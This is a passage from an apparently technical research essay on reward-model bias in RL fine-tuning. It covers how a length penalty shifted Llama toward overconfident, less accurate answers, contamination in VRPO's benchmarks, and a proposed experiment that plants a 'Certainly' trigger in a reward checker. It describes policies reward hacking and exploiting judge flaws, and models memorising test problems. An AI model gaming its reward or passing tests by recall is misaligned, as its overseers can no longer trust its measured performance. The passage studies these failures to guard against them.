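This affects VRPO's results. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker model in VRPO's main mathematics test, reproduced the rest word for word for 21% of MATH-500 problems, 34% of AMC problems and 13% of AIME 2024 problems. A new value model changes how noisy the updates are and how often clipping takes effect, so it could help such a model recall answers without correcting any reward. Testing on newly generated problems avoids this difficulty, and Zhu and colleagues' experiments with Llama reduce it.

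### When a bias moves to another feature

A method can remove the bias that researchers measure but leave the policy exploiting a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a reward model's scores minus a length penalty, using four random seeds for each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
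| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. One plausible reason is that cutting length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to give higher scores to text that sounds confident.

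A fixed test set can miss this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that with the same original reward, edited reward and test set, one starting policy can improve while another switches to a different bias. The test scores are identical in both cases, even if the test includes the true reward for every response, because the trained policies write responses that the test set doesn't represent.

They also re-examined a published method that removes the link between reward and length. Across all responses to a set of prompts, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, though, the four strongest reward models now penalised length, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one. In a survey of 30 published methods, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a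 bias rather than moved it.

The average score of VRPO's phone assistant fell late in training although its responses stayed the same length, so something other than length must have got worse. The policy may have begun to exploit another weakness in the reward model, but we can't tell because Zhu and colleagues didn't track other features.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the true reward on the trained policy's own responses, along with at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating this from two different starting policies. The result still covers only the features measured. The disagreement cases should likewise come from the current policy, not only from a set collected before training.

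### A decisive experiment

All five measurements fit into one experiment. The problems would be newly generated arithmetic with exact answers, so a program can supply the true reward for every response with little compute. The checker used in training would accept every right answer, and also any wrong answer in a response that opens with "Certainly". A short round of fine-tuning would make a small model open 40% of its responses this way. If half of its answers are wrong, however the response opens, 20% of the rewards are wrong at the start.

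The trigger is deliberately placed at the beginning, where bootstrapping gives the value model the most influence and correction is most likely to work.

| Arm | Value model | Policy's λ | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Trained on observed rewards | 0.95 and 1 | The damage without any remedy |
| VRPO | Bottleneck and language losses added | 0.95 and 1 | The claimed correction |
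| Slowed PPO | As in ordinary PPO, with a lower learning rate | 0.95 | The effect of slower learning |
| Constant | Always 0.5 | 0.95 | The effect of weaker early advantages |
| Truthful | Trained on true rewards | 0.95 and 1 | Roughly the most a value model could correct |

The main comparison is between VRPO and slowed PPO at λ = 0.95. If final accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, ten seeds per arm give about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference. Ten seeds also reduce the risk that an ineffective remedy appears to work by chance. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten runs collapsed after the policy found a flaw in its judge. At that rate, three runs with an ineffective remedy would all avoid collapse one time in eight.

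The eight combinations in the table would take 80 runs. Training ordinary PPO, VRPO and slowed PPO with clean rewards, random flips and scattered wrong answer keys would take another 45, with five seeds for each method under each condition. The planted errors should again make 20% of the initial rewards wrong. The total of 125 runs is about 30% more than the 96 language-model runs in Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO.

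For each run, the researchers would record:

- accuracy on 2,000 new problems, which has a standard error of about 1 point
- how often responses open with "Certainly", along with their length and expressed confidence
- the value model's predictions on 16 responses to each of 500 problems, at five points in training
- the cosine between the average updates, from 20,000 responses at three points in training.

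The tests would compare the arms at equal KL divergence and at equal observed reward. They would continue until the slower runs had moved as far from the initial policy as ordinary PPO had when its accuracy peaked and fell.

If VRPO corrects the planted bias, it should produce "Certainly" less often than slowed PPO does at the same distance, have a higher cosine, and lose this lead at λ = 1. Its value model should also predict low rewards for wrong answers that open with "Certainly". If VRPO helps with scattered wrong keys but not with "Certainly", it corrects errors only where the rewards on other problems are a reliable guide. If slowed PPO matches VRPO everywhere, VRPO is a form of smoothing. The main comparison should be repeated with a second model family before anyone generalises from it.

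The papers on VRPO, DVPO, DFPO and RFPO don't report such an experiment. Part of it might not need new training. Zhu and colleagues measured how many of Llama's training labels were correct, so they must have had trusted answers to compare the labels with. If they kept the value models from those runs, they could test the models on the wrongly labelled problems and see whether the predictions follow the labels or the right answers.
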